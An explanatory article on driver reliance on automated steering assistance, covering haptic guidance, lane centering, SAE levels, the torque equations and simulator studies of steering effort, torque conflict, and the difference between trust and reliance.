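# Driver reliance on automated steering assistance and its effects on steering effort and attentiveness

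## How steering assistance works and how its effects on drivers are studied

Automated steering assistance helps the driver keep the car in its lane. Some systems add a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. Others steer continuously while the driver supervises. Researchers study how much drivers come to rely on these systems, how much less physical effort they then put into steering, and whether they also pay less attention to the road.

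The evidence comes from two largely separate groups of researchers. Engineers build experimental steering systems in laboratories and measure the torque, or turning force, on the wheel to a small fraction of a newton metre. Road-safety researchers study commercially available features as ordinary owners use them. The two groups rarely examine the same system, so a laboratory result may not hold for a production car.

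### Kinds of assistance

The mildest kind of steering assistance is lane keeping assistance. It acts only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line, giving the steering a brief push back toward the lane.

Haptic guidance ("haptic" means to do with touch) uses a motor that continuously applies torque to the wheel while the driver steers, and the driver feels it through the hands. *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, by Steele and Gillespie, describes an early design from the University of Michigan in which the motor pulled the wheel towards the angle that would bring the vehicle back to its path. The pull was proportional to the difference between that angle and the actual one, so the driver felt a kind of notch in the wheel's travel, which moved as the correct angle changed. Steele and Gillespie compare this to a teacher keeping a hand on the wheel beside a learner.

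Lane centering, the production form of steering assistance, steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of the lane. Manufacturers usually pair it with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance. Hands-on versions require the driver to keep hold of the wheel, while hands-free versions allow the driver to let go under certain conditions, typically on motorways the manufacturer has mapped.

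Researchers also classify these systems by who is steering at a given moment. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) traces the term "shared control" to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined it in 1978 as human and machine working on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they work on it at different times. Haptic guidance is shared control, while most commercial systems use traded control.

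Production systems differ in how they respond when the driver steers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared four systems in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, a design known as cooperative steering. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centering the car as soon as the driver steered.

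### SAE levels and the driver's duties

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the scale usually used to classify automation in cars. It has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE International counts a feature as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving on a sustained basis, which excludes lane keeping assistance because it intervenes only momentarily. At Level 1, a feature continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 the car controls both at once.

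The levels in the table come from PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), except the one for haptic guidance. That level follows from SAE's definition, because the system acts continuously but only on the steering. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between car manufacturers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

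| Assistance | SAE level | What the driver must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping assistance | 0 | Steer throughout and control speed |
| Haptic guidance | 1 | Steer together with the system and control speed |
| Lane centering alone | 1 | Supervise the steering, correct it when needed and control speed |
| Hands-on lane centering with adaptive cruise control | 2 | Hold the wheel, watch the road and step in when needed |
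| Hands-free lane centering with adaptive cruise control | 2 | Watch the road and be ready to take the wheel |

Level 2 includes systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. PARTS defines the Level 2 combination as a system that "may or may not require driver hands on the wheel", and the driver must supervise it constantly either way. According to the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, drivers are driving whenever such features are on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) likewise describes drivers with lane centering as having roughly the same responsibilities as drivers of cars with no automation.

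SAE International states explicitly that a level describes the role the designers expect of the driver, whether or not the driver fulfills it. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Two drivers in identical Level 2 cars can therefore differ greatly in how attentive they are.

### How common partial automation is

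Partial automation, the Level 2 combination, is now common on new cars but still uncommon among all cars on the road. Among the nine manufacturers in the PARTS data, which cover about 80% of the US market, the share of vehicles with lane centering rose from 0.8% in model year 2015 to 53.9% in model year 2023. The share with partial automation rose from zero in model year 2016 to 33.8% in 2023. The 2023 figures include only vehicles built by the end of July.

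Cars last a long time, so the fleet changes slowly. The National Safety Council puts the average age of an American passenger vehicle at 12.8 years. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, estimates that about 5% of vehicles registered in the United States in 2023 had adaptive cruise control with lane centering. The National Safety Council cites a newer HLDI forecast of 24% by 2029. Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94 Percent by 2035* (2026) forecasts that Level 2 systems will reach 65% penetration worldwide by 2035.

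Ford publishes unusually detailed figures on the use of BlueCruise, its driving assistance system. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on December 3, in *The price is really the point*, that drivers had covered more than one billion hands-free miles with it across North America and 18 European countries. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that Ford launched the system in 2021 and that drivers reached one billion miles in the autumn of 2026. Ford put the total at just over 600 million in its review of 2025, so close to 400 million of those miles were driven in 2026.

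Carscoops reports 264 million hands-free miles in 2025 and 1.22 million equipped vehicles worldwide, a fleet 80% larger than the year before. That is only about 220 miles per vehicle using the fleet size at the end of the year, or 390 using the size at the start. Price probably explains part of this low average. After a three-month trial, owners pay $49.99 a month or $495 a year, and some presumably let the feature lapse. A car with the hardware may therefore do very little hands-free driving, which matters for any study that relies only on records of factory equipment.

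The hardware is also coming to cheaper vehicles. Ford will install it in every Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027 with a starting price of $28,350. Lichtenberg notes that Ford has not yet announced the price of activating the feature.

### The torques on the steering column

The steering column connects the wheel to the mechanism that turns the front tyres. For a simulator at the University of Tokyo, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, describe its motion with one equation:

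$$J_s\ddot{\varphi} + B_s\dot{\varphi} = T_d + T_h + T_a$$

Here φ is the angle of the steering wheel, and the right-hand side adds up three torques.

- T_d is driver torque, the turning force that the driver applies to the wheel.
- T_h is guidance torque, which the assistance system applies to the same wheel. In manual driving it is zero.
- T_a is aligning torque, which comes from the tyres. When the front tyres point to one side of the direction in which they are travelling, the road pushes them back into line, and the driver feels the wheel pulling towards the centre.

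The left-hand side describes how the steering responds. J_s is the steering system's inertia, its resistance to changes in turning speed, and it multiplies the wheel's angular acceleration. B_s is damping, a drag that grows with turning speed.

On a long, even bend the wheel stays still, so both terms on the left of the equation vanish and the three torques must cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that the tyres pull the wheel towards the centre with 3 newton metres. Without assistance, the driver must apply 3 newton metres against them. If the system supplies 2, the driver needs to supply 1, and if it supplies 3, the driver needs to supply none. If it supplies 4, a driver who wants to stay on the same line must apply 1 newton metre against the system, which is called torque conflict. Experimenters have to measure how much drivers actually ease off when assistance is available, because that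 depends on their behaviour.

In the Tokyo simulator, a computer calculated the guidance torque from two errors. One was the car's distance from the lane centre, measured at a near point on the road ahead, and the other was the difference between the car's heading and the lane's direction, measured at a far point. The computer multiplied each error and its rate of change by constants and added the results. Because the target was always the lane centre, such a system would also resist a driver who steered around an obstacle in the lane.

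Wang and colleagues limited the guidance torque to 5 newton metres so that the driver could always override it. A driver can cancel even the strongest guidance by adding 5 newton metres to the torque the manoeuvre would otherwise need. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, this takes an extra force of about 26 newtons at the rim, equal to the weight of about 2.7 kilograms.

This holds only where a mechanical linkage joins the driver's wheel to the steering. In steer-by-wire cars, which transmit the driver's input to the front wheels electronically, designers can blend the two commands instead of adding torques. Marcano and colleagues write the blend as u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d, where u_a is the system's command, u_d is the driver's, and λ is the system's share of authority, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the driver's input has no effect, however hard they turn the wheel. Even with a mechanical linkage,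 the cap guarantees only that the driver is strong enough to override the system. A driver whose hands are in their lap, or who has not noticed the car drifting, contributes no torque.

### How cars sense the driver

A torque sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The one in the Tokyo simulator could detect differences as small as 0.005 newton metres. In production cars, the sensor usually measures the twist of a thin bar inside the column, a reading that electric power steering also needs. Many hands-on systems use the same signal to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and issue an attention reminder if the signal stays near zero for too long. The sensor does not measure where the driver is looking, and it may not detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it.

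The other device is a camera that faces the driver, with software that estimates the direction of the head or eyes. Super Cruise uses this method and does not require hands on the wheel, but it issues an alert when the driver looks away for too long, according to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*. IIHS wants cars to monitor both the eyes and the hands. For the ratings in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS engineers covered the camera lens, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down and take their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars, they also had the driver hold a foam block about the size of a phone.

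### Kinds of study

Most research on haptic guidance takes place in driving simulators, and Marcano and colleagues found few experiments in real vehicles. Simulators are attractive because experimenters can give every participant the same bend, record driver torque and guidance torque together, and switch the guidance off halfway round the bend without endangering anyone.

The driving in these simulator experiments is artificial. Wang and colleagues analysed data from 14 men with an average age of 26.6. The simulator held the speed at 60 kilometres per hour, so the participants never touched the pedals, and they were told to keep both hands on the wheel and follow the lane centre as accurately as possible. These constraints make the torque data clean, but they also meant that nobody was free to let go of the wheel or pick up a phone. Steele and Gillespie used a cruder set-up, in which 22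 volunteers sat on a parked John Deere tractor in front of a 15-inch monitor that showed a wire-frame road.

Test-track studies use real cars and tyres, and drivers feel real sideways forces in bends. Steele and Gillespie describe a 1992 experiment in which Schumann and Naab fitted a BMW 730i with a camera-guided steering system and used either a sound or a vibration in the wheel to try to stop drivers from overtaking. More than half the drivers responded to neither. However, track sessions are short, and participants know the hazards are staged.

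In an instrumented road trial, researchers put cameras and data loggers in cars that people drive on public roads, sometimes for months. This is the best way to find out what drivers do with their eyes and hands when no experimenter has given them a task. But drivers choose when to switch the assistance on, and they tend to do so on easy roads, so researchers have to correct for differences between roads when they compare assisted and manual driving. Serious crashes are too rare to show up in most of these trials.

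Surveys are an inexpensive way to learn what owners believe. In its study of cooperative steering, IIHS showed owners a video of a driver making a gentle manoeuvre to check whether they understood how their own cars would respond. Such misunderstandings are hard to detect from driving data. But owners may misremember their habits or describe them too favourably, so surveys are weaker evidence of how people drive.

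Crash investigators work backwards from individual crashes. S&P Global's *NHTSA probes Ford's BlueCruise after fatalities in US* (2024) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into BlueCruise in 2024 that included crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, both of which the National Transportation Safety Board was also investigating. Such an inquiry can establish in detail how the assistance and the driver failed together, but not how often this happens, because investigators don't examine trips that end safely.

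Statisticians study crash frequency using crash records and insurance claims. IIHS found that partial automation in certain BMW and Nissan vehicles brought no safety benefit beyond that of crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* uses the largest data set of this type, which links equipment data for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The equipment data show whether a car had lane centering, but not whether the driver was using it at the time of the crash. Police reports do not include steering torque, so figures for steering effort come mainly from simulators and test tracks.

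## Steering effort: what it is and how much assistance reduces it

Steering effort is the physical work of turning the steering wheel and holding it in place. Researchers usually calculate it from driver torque, most often as a root mean square:

$$T_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{t}\int_0^{t} T_d^2\,d\tau}$$

Here T_d is driver torque and t is the length of the drive. Squaring stops leftward and rightward torques from cancelling out and gives large torques extra weight.

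The word "work" is used loosely here. In mechanics, work is torque multiplied by the angle through which the wheel turns, so a driver who holds the wheel still against the force from the tyres through a long bend does no work. The driver's arms still tire, and the root mean square of torque reflects that effort.

Some researchers average the size of the torque instead, and others add up the squared torque over the whole drive. The choice affects the percentages they report. If a driver applies half as much torque throughout a drive, the root mean square and the average both fall by 50%, but the sum of squared torque falls by 75%.

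### Steering activity, grip and mental workload

Steering activity is how much the wheel moves. Researchers measure it by the wheel's angle or by its reversal rate, which is how often the wheel changes direction. Activity differs from effort because a driver can apply a large torque to a wheel that barely moves, or very little to one that a motor is turning. Scholtens (2018), in *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation*, uses driver torque as a measure of physical effort and the reversal rate as a sign of workload.

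Grip is how tightly the driver holds the wheel. A torque sensor cannot measure it, so researchers estimate it with surface electromyography, which uses electrodes on the forearm to record the muscles' electrical activity. Some treat this activity as a measure of steering effort itself. It includes the strain of tensing the arm but does not show how much of that strain goes into turning the wheel.

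Mental workload is how demanding the driver finds the task. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. It yields a score out of 100.

Mental workload can rise sharply while steering effort stays the same. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, had 18 people swerve into the next lane and back in a simulator. On some runs the drivers also heard a new number every three seconds and had to add it to the one before. During manual steering, the arithmetic raised their average workload score from 44 to 71. It had no significant effect on driver torque, though distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip under one type of guidance. Haptic guidance clearly reduced driver torque but had no significant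 overall effect on the workload score.

### The Tokyo study of forearm muscle signals

*Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment at the University of Tokyo that recorded torque, wheel angle and grip together. The participants were ten men aged 20 to 25, none of whom drove more than once a week. In a simulator that held the speed at 50 kilometres per hour, each man changed lanes around a row of cones and then returned to his original lane, five times in each of five conditions.

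The simulator again calculated guidance torque from errors in position and heading, but relative to a smooth lane-change path instead of the lane centre. The researchers then multiplied this torque by a factor K. "Strong" guidance had a K of 1, half the value the system would have needed to change lanes by itself, and "normal" guidance had a K of 0.5. In the two adaptive conditions, K depended on g, the driver's grip as a fraction of his maximum. One condition weakened the guidance as the driver gripped harder, and the other strengthened it.

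| Condition | K | Driver torque, root mean square (newton metres) | Change from manual | Peak wheel angle to one side (degrees) | Grip (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 1.096 | – | 39.6 | 8.10 |
| Normal guidance | 0.5 | 0.786 | −28% | 41.8 | 7.86 |
| Strong guidance | 1 | 0.596 | −46% | 47.2 | 8.66 |
| Weaker with tighter grip | 1 − g | 0.657 | −40% | 38.3 | 7.58 |
| Stronger with tighter grip | g | 0.884 | −19% | 40.3 | 7.86 |

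All four kinds of guidance reduced driver torque significantly. Strong guidance reduced it most, by almost half, but it also raised the peak wheel angle by 19%, probably because the motor turned the wheel further than the men would have done themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both torque and wheel angle, since either one alone would misrepresent the driver's steering workload. The differences in grip were small enough to be due to chance.

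On the questionnaire's effort scale, drivers rated only the two adaptive versions significantly lower than manual steering, even though one of them, the version that strengthened with grip, had reduced torque the least. With only ten drivers, these ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that people do not judge effort by torque alone.

The experiment supports adaptive guidance less than the paper's title might suggest. The drivers used only about 8% of their maximum grip, so typical K was about 0.92 in the version that weakened with grip, almost as strong as strong guidance, and only about 0.08 in the version that strengthened with grip. Across the five conditions, driver torque falls at every step as K rises. The torque difference between strong guidance and the version that weakened with grip was well within chance. Most of the saving in effort may therefore have come from the strength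 of the guidance rather than its adaptation. Adaptation may have helped to keep the wheel angle down, perhaps because the motor eased off when the driver tensed.

The 2021 experiment has the same problem. Its adaptive guidance reduced driver torque more than its fixed guidance, but the fixed guidance ran at only 25% of the strength needed for an automatic lane change. At the drivers' average grip, about 7% of maximum, the adaptive guidance ran at roughly 93% of that strength.

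### The Delft study of levels of support

*Haptic steering support* (Huijsing, 2022) reports the largest reduction in steering effort, from an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Huijsing tested 18 drivers (6 women and 12 men, median age 25). They drove a simulated car at a fixed 80 kilometres per hour along an empty single-lane road with 12 fairly tight curves. Huijsing asked them to drive as they normally would and keep both hands on the wheel.

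The system produced two kinds of torque. Feedback torque corrects errors, so the system applies it only when the car strays from the system's intended line. Feedforward torque steers the car for an upcoming curve, even if the car is exactly on that line. Huijsing kept the feedback settings constant and tested five levels of feedforward torque from 0.25 to 1, a scale she calls the level of haptic support. At 1, the system could steer round the curves without the driver. The sixth condition was manual driving.

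Huijsing generated the intended line with a mathematical model of a driver. The line cut curves moderately rather than following the lane centre, and it was close to the average path her participants took when driving manually.

At the highest level of assistance, steering effort was 81% lower than in manual driving. Huijsing measured effort as the sum of squared torque, which gives larger percentage reductions than the root mean square. An 81% drop in squared torque corresponds to a drop of about 56% in the root mean square, and the 46% reduction under strong guidance in Tokyo would be about 70% on the Delft measure. The two results are therefore closer than they first appear, especially since the strongest Delft system could steer the whole route and the Tokyo system could not.

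In the curves, drivers still applied about 30% of the torque they used in manual driving, even when the system could have done all the steering. The wheel reversed direction about half as often as in manual driving, and some participants found the task "slightly boring and extremely easy".

Steering effort was significantly higher at the lowest assistance level, 0.25, than in manual driving, though Huijsing had expected it to be about the same. In the middle of the curves, the feedforward torque was too small to help much, and drivers mostly pushed against the feedback torque.

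Huijsing also measured torque conflict, by adding up the gap between driver torque and guidance torque over every moment when the two were opposed:

$$M = \sum_{\text{conflict}} |T_d - T_h|\,\Delta t$$

Here Δt is the short interval between measurements. If the driver applies 1 newton metre to the left and the system applies 2 to the right, the gap between them is 3 newton metres, and each second of this adds 3 to the total.

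Conflict was 70% lower at the two highest levels of support than at the lowest. Manual driving involves no guidance and therefore no conflict, so it can't serve as the baseline for this figure, as it does for the 81%. The abstract of the later conference paper, *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026), gives the two figures side by side without their baselines, so readers could easily take both as comparisons with manual driving.

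The definition of conflict may also have exaggerated the drop. Huijsing ignored opposing driver torques below a tenth of the strongest guidance torque. Stronger guidance raises that threshold, so the same gentle resistance could count as conflict under weak guidance but not under strong guidance. Huijsing acknowledges this effect on straight sections of road. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because conflict also fell in the middle of curves and drivers rated the stronger settings more highly.

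### How disagreement raises driver torque

*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), a computer simulation of overtaking, distinguishes two types of conflict between driver and system. They may plan different manoeuvres, or they may both plan to overtake but follow different paths. Experiments on steering effort mostly concern conflicts over the path, and curves are the usual example. Many drivers like to cut a curve by moving towards its inside edge, while many guidance systems aim for the lane centre.

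If a driver steering manually has to hold 2 newton metres against the tyres on a steady bend, a system that contributes 1.5 newton metres leaves the driver holding 0.5.

- The first driver is happy with the system's line. The system pushes the wheel into the bend with 1.5 newton metres, and the driver supplies the remaining 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. This is 75% less than in manual driving.
- The second driver wants to cut the bend and holds the car nearer the inside edge. The system responds to this as an error and pushes the wheel outwards with 1.5 newton metres. The tyres and the motor now pull the same way, so the driver has to hold 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. This is 75% more than in manual driving.

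The example ignores that a cut line is slightly gentler, which would reduce the pull of the tyres a little. It also assumes that the first driver accepts all the help offered. In practice, how much help a driver accepts depends on their reliance, which Wang and colleagues represent with a separate parameter in their model of driver behaviour.

Few drivers would steer against the system throughout a bend, but doing so even briefly can cancel out the savings in effort. Suppose a driver holds 3.5 newton metres for a third of the bend and 0.5 for the rest. The average torque is 1.5 newton metres, a quarter less than in manual driving, but the root mean square is about 2.06, slightly more than in manual driving. Two researchers using these different measures could therefore disagree about whether the assistance reduced the driver's effort on the same drive.

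*Design and Evaluation of a Workload-Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Framework*, by Weng, Luo and colleagues, reports how much torque drivers applied when an automated system steered along the same path as them or a different one. Eight students shared the steering of a simulated military vehicle with the system and tried to follow the centreline of a track. They applied an average of 0.18 newton metres when the system also followed the centreline, and 0.99, more than five times as much, when the researchers shifted its path 0.8 metres to one side. The students never steered without the system, so the experiment cannot establish whether the well-aligned system saved them any effort.

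The Michigan group also tested guidance that weakened as the driver pushed harder. With the same 0.8-metre shift, it cut average driver torque from 0.99 to 0.45 newton metres, and the students followed the centreline no less accurately. This is better evidence for adaptive guidance than the Tokyo results, because the Michigan system adjusted mainly to driver torque, which rises when a driver resists. The Tokyo system adjusted to grip, which hardly changed between conditions.

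Conflict with the driver is hard to avoid if a system aims for the exact centre of the lane. Oudshoorn, Kolekar and colleagues (2018), in *Design of time-to-lane-crossing based haptic steering guidance*, point out that drivers are content to stay within margins they consider safe and do not try to minimise their distance from the centre. In the Delft group's simulator, 24 students steering manually at 130 kilometres per hour were on average 28 centimetres from the centre of a lane 3 metres wide. Guidance towards the centre reduced this to 20 centimetres, using an average guidance torque of about 0.68 newton metres. This is better lane keeping by the usual standard, but a driver who was comfortable at 28 centimetres may experience it as interference. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that drivers applied more torque with haptic guidance than without it, which researchers attributed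 to such mismatches.

One remedy is to make the system's line more like the driver's. Scholtens recorded 16 people driving manually and used a driver model to work out the line each tended to take through curves. About a week later, they drove with four set-ups: no guidance, an older system that aimed for the lane centre, a new system that followed the group's average line, and the new system fitted to each person's own line. Both versions of the new system reduced driver torque compared with manual driving and with the older system. The published account, *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018), reports that driver torque was lower than with the older system by a factor of 3.2, and conflicts were less frequent by a factor of 2.3.

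The older system used only feedback torque, and the new one added feedforward torque. Scholtens and colleagues attribute the reduction in conflict to both this change and the new line. Fitting the line to each individual raised usefulness and satisfaction scores only marginally above those for the average line, so a line that suits typical drivers may provide most of the benefit.

### When assistance lowers effort and when it raises it

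Stronger guidance has had opposite effects on steering effort in different experiments. Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014), in *Analysis of human-machine cooperation when driving*, compared five strengths of guidance with no assistance. Drivers and the system cooperated best when the guidance was fairly weak, and stronger guidance brought no further benefit. According to Huijsing's summary, steering effort fell at low and medium strengths but rose significantly at the highest, as drivers competed with the system for control of the wheel. In her own experiment, the weakest guidance raised effort and the strongest lowered it most.

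The most likely explanation is that the two studies strengthened different kinds of assistance. Huijsing increased only the feedforward torque, along a line that her participants roughly followed anyway, so each increase replaced torque they would otherwise have applied. The system that Mars and colleagues tested had a different design, and if its path differed from the one drivers wanted, strengthening it would have given them more torque to push against. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both systems with the same drivers on the same road.

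On this reading, the direction of the guidance matters more than its strength. Assistance lowers steering effort when it pushes the wheel the way the driver is about to turn it, and more torque then saves more effort, up to the amount the curve requires. If the driver wants a different line, assistance raises effort, and more torque raises it further. Differences in timing can also put the driver and the system in conflict, even when their lines are similar. At Huijsing's highest settings, most of the remaining conflict occurred as drivers entered and left curves, and when leaving they tended to ease off slightly sooner than the system did.

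Mars and colleagues found that more intervention may be preferable when drivers cannot see the road well, as in fog. A driver who can barely see the next bend probably has no firm preference for a particular line through it, and so has less reason to resist the assistance.

These experiments probably don't fully show how people respond to unwelcome guidance, because participants had to keep driving with the system the researchers chose. Drivers who find guidance annoying may turn it off, as Scholtens points out, and then do all the steering themselves.

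## Reliance: how it differs from trust and why it lowers steering effort

Reliance is how much a driver lets the assistance steer. It is a behaviour, so an observer can in principle see it. A driver who rests a light hand on the wheel while the motor turns it through a bend is relying on the system, whereas one who grips the wheel and steers against the motor is not.

Reliance comes in degrees. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See simplify reliance to a choice between switching automation on and off, but they note that it is often more graded. In steering, the driver can supply all of the torque, none of it or any share in between.

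### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For steering assistance, trust is how far the driver expects the system to keep the car safely in its lane on a road where it might not. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes Lee and See's definition as the most widely adopted one for trust in automation. It also points out that researchers often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, although trust influences reliance without determining it.

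Suppose a driver does not trust her car's lane centering because she has seen it drift towards a lorry, but late at night she is tired, so she switches it on and lets it steer. Her reliance is high despite her low trust. Another driver thinks the same system is excellent but doesn't switch it on because he is a minute from his exit. Lee and See note that people may not use automation they trust because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

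Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that busy people may rely on automation because they have little mental capacity to spare, not necessarily because they trust it. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people rely on automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task. A nervous driver may therefore use a system that a more confident driver who trusts it equally would leave off.

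The Tokyo experiment with mental arithmetic may contain an example of reliance caused by workload. Wang and colleagues interpret the distracted drivers' looser grip as a way of following the fixed guidance, which let them complete the manoeuvre in less time. The looser grip was only a tendency, but mental arithmetic is unlikely to have increased the drivers' trust in the steering system.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. The review covers automation in general, and the relationship may be closer for steering.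 Still, a survey showing that owners trust lane centering is poor evidence of how much they let it steer.

Trust and reliance can nevertheless move together when conditions change for everyone. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car, which allowed them to watch videos while it drove. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on driving well. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, while manual takeovers rose from an average of 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. It is unclear from these group averages whether the people who trusted the car least also took over most. Some drivers may simply have grabbed the wheel because the car swerved.

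### Acceptance, use and compliance

Acceptance is a driver's willingness to have a system and use it. An owner may pay for lane centering because it makes traffic jams less tedious, but steer through roadworks herself because she expects it to fail there. She accepts the system but neither trusts it nor relies on it at roadworks. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure acceptance and trust separately.

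Using a steering assistance system means only that it is on. A driver with haptic guidance may still hold the wheel firmly and follow the line he would have taken without it. He is using the guidance but hardly relying on it. The distinction between use and reliance almost disappears in hands-free driving, because a driver who has let go of the wheel is leaving all the steering to the car.

Compliance is following a warning or recommendation. Kohn and colleagues contrast it with reliance, which they describe as passive, in that the person leaves the automation alone when there is no warning. A driver who puts her hands back on the wheel at every attention reminder is complying, but between reminders she may rely on the car to do all the steering.

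When the driver and the car take turns steering, researchers can measure reliance by counting takeovers or timing how long the system stays on. These measures do not work for haptic guidance, because the driver and the motor both steer continuously. Researchers instead have to infer reliance from how the driver responds to the guidance torque.

### The Tokyo model of reliance

Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of a driver following a lane, to go with their equation for the steering column. They assume that drivers weigh what they see of the road against what they feel through the wheel, and that these weights reflect how much the drivers rely on the guidance.

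In the model, the driver first judges by eye the same two kinds of error as the guidance system: e_y, the distance from the lane centre at a near point, and e_θ, the heading error at a far point. In the team's simulations, the driver's points lie 0.3 seconds and 1 second ahead, which at 60 kilometres per hour is 5 metres and about 17 metres. The near point helps the driver stay in the middle of the lane, and the far point helps in anticipating bends.

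The driver then turns these two errors into a target wheel angle, φ′:

$$\varphi'(t) = a_1\,e_y(t-t_p) + a_2\int_0^{t-t_p} e_y(\tau)\,d\tau + a_3\,e_\theta(t-t_p)$$

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how strongly the driver reacts to each error. The integral grows while the car stays to one side of the centre, so the driver eventually corrects even a small offset. The delay t_p is the time the driver needs to process what they see before acting.

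Finally, the arms turn the target angle into driver torque:

$$t_{nms}\dot{T}_d + T_d = K_d\varphi' + K_{nms}(\varphi'-\varphi) - K_{hg}T_h$$

T_d is driver torque, T_h is guidance torque and φ is the actual wheel angle, as in the column equation. The constant t_nms is 0.1 seconds and accounts for the time muscles take to build up force. The right-hand side has three terms.

- K_dφ′ is the driver's own steering. The gain K_d is the torque the driver applies for each radian of target angle.
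- K_nms(φ′ − φ) is a reflex that resists anything pushing the wheel away from the target angle. Wang and colleagues set K_nms to 1 for everyone.
- K_hgT_h is the driver's reaction to the guidance. K_hg runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0 means that the driver relies heavily on the guidance.

A K_hg of 0 stands for heavy reliance because the driver does not react to the guidance at all, so the motor can move the wheel. A driver with a K_hg of 1 subtracts the whole guidance torque from their own. The wheel then receives the same total torque as in manual driving, so the guidance cannot change where the car goes even though it is on. In the forearm-muscle experiment, Wang and colleagues describe the same choice in physical terms, saying that drivers can rely on guidance or resist it by adjusting their arm admittance, which is how readily the arm gives way when pushed.

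### A worked example

For their simulations, the Tokyo team represented each degree of reliance by a pair of gains, lowering K_d and K_hg together as reliance increased. Suppose that a bend calls for a target wheel angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, and that the guidance pushes the wheel into the bend with 0.6 newton metres. If the torque is steady and the wheel is at its target angle, the delay and reflex terms vanish, which leaves:

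$$T_d = K_d\varphi' - K_{hg}T_h$$

| Setting | K_d | K_hg | Own steering, K_dφ′ (newton metres) | Reaction to guidance, K_hgT_h (newton metres) | Driver torque (newton metres) | Driver and guidance together (newton metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4 | – | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Low reliance | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Middle reliance | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| High reliance | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

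Driver torque falls at each step, as expected if reliance reduces effort, but the fall comes entirely from the lower K_d. The column equation adds guidance torque to driver torque, so helpful guidance has the same sign as the driver's own steering. Subtracting K_hgT_h therefore reduces driver torque, and a lower K_hg makes that reduction smaller. If K_d stayed at 4 while K_hg fell from 1 to 0, driver torque would rise from 1.4 to 2.0 newton metres. In the table, halving K_d removes 1.0 newton metre, which outweighs the 0.6 that the lower K_hg adds.

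The K_hg term raises driver torque when the guidance pushes the wrong way. If the motor pushed out of the bend with 0.6 newton metres, the low-reliance driver would apply 2.6 newton metres and keep the total at 2.0. The high-reliance driver would still apply 1.0, leaving a total of 0.4, and the wheel would swing back towards the centre. K_hg therefore describes how far drivers cancel out the guidance, whether it helps or hinders them, but does not directly measure their steering effort.

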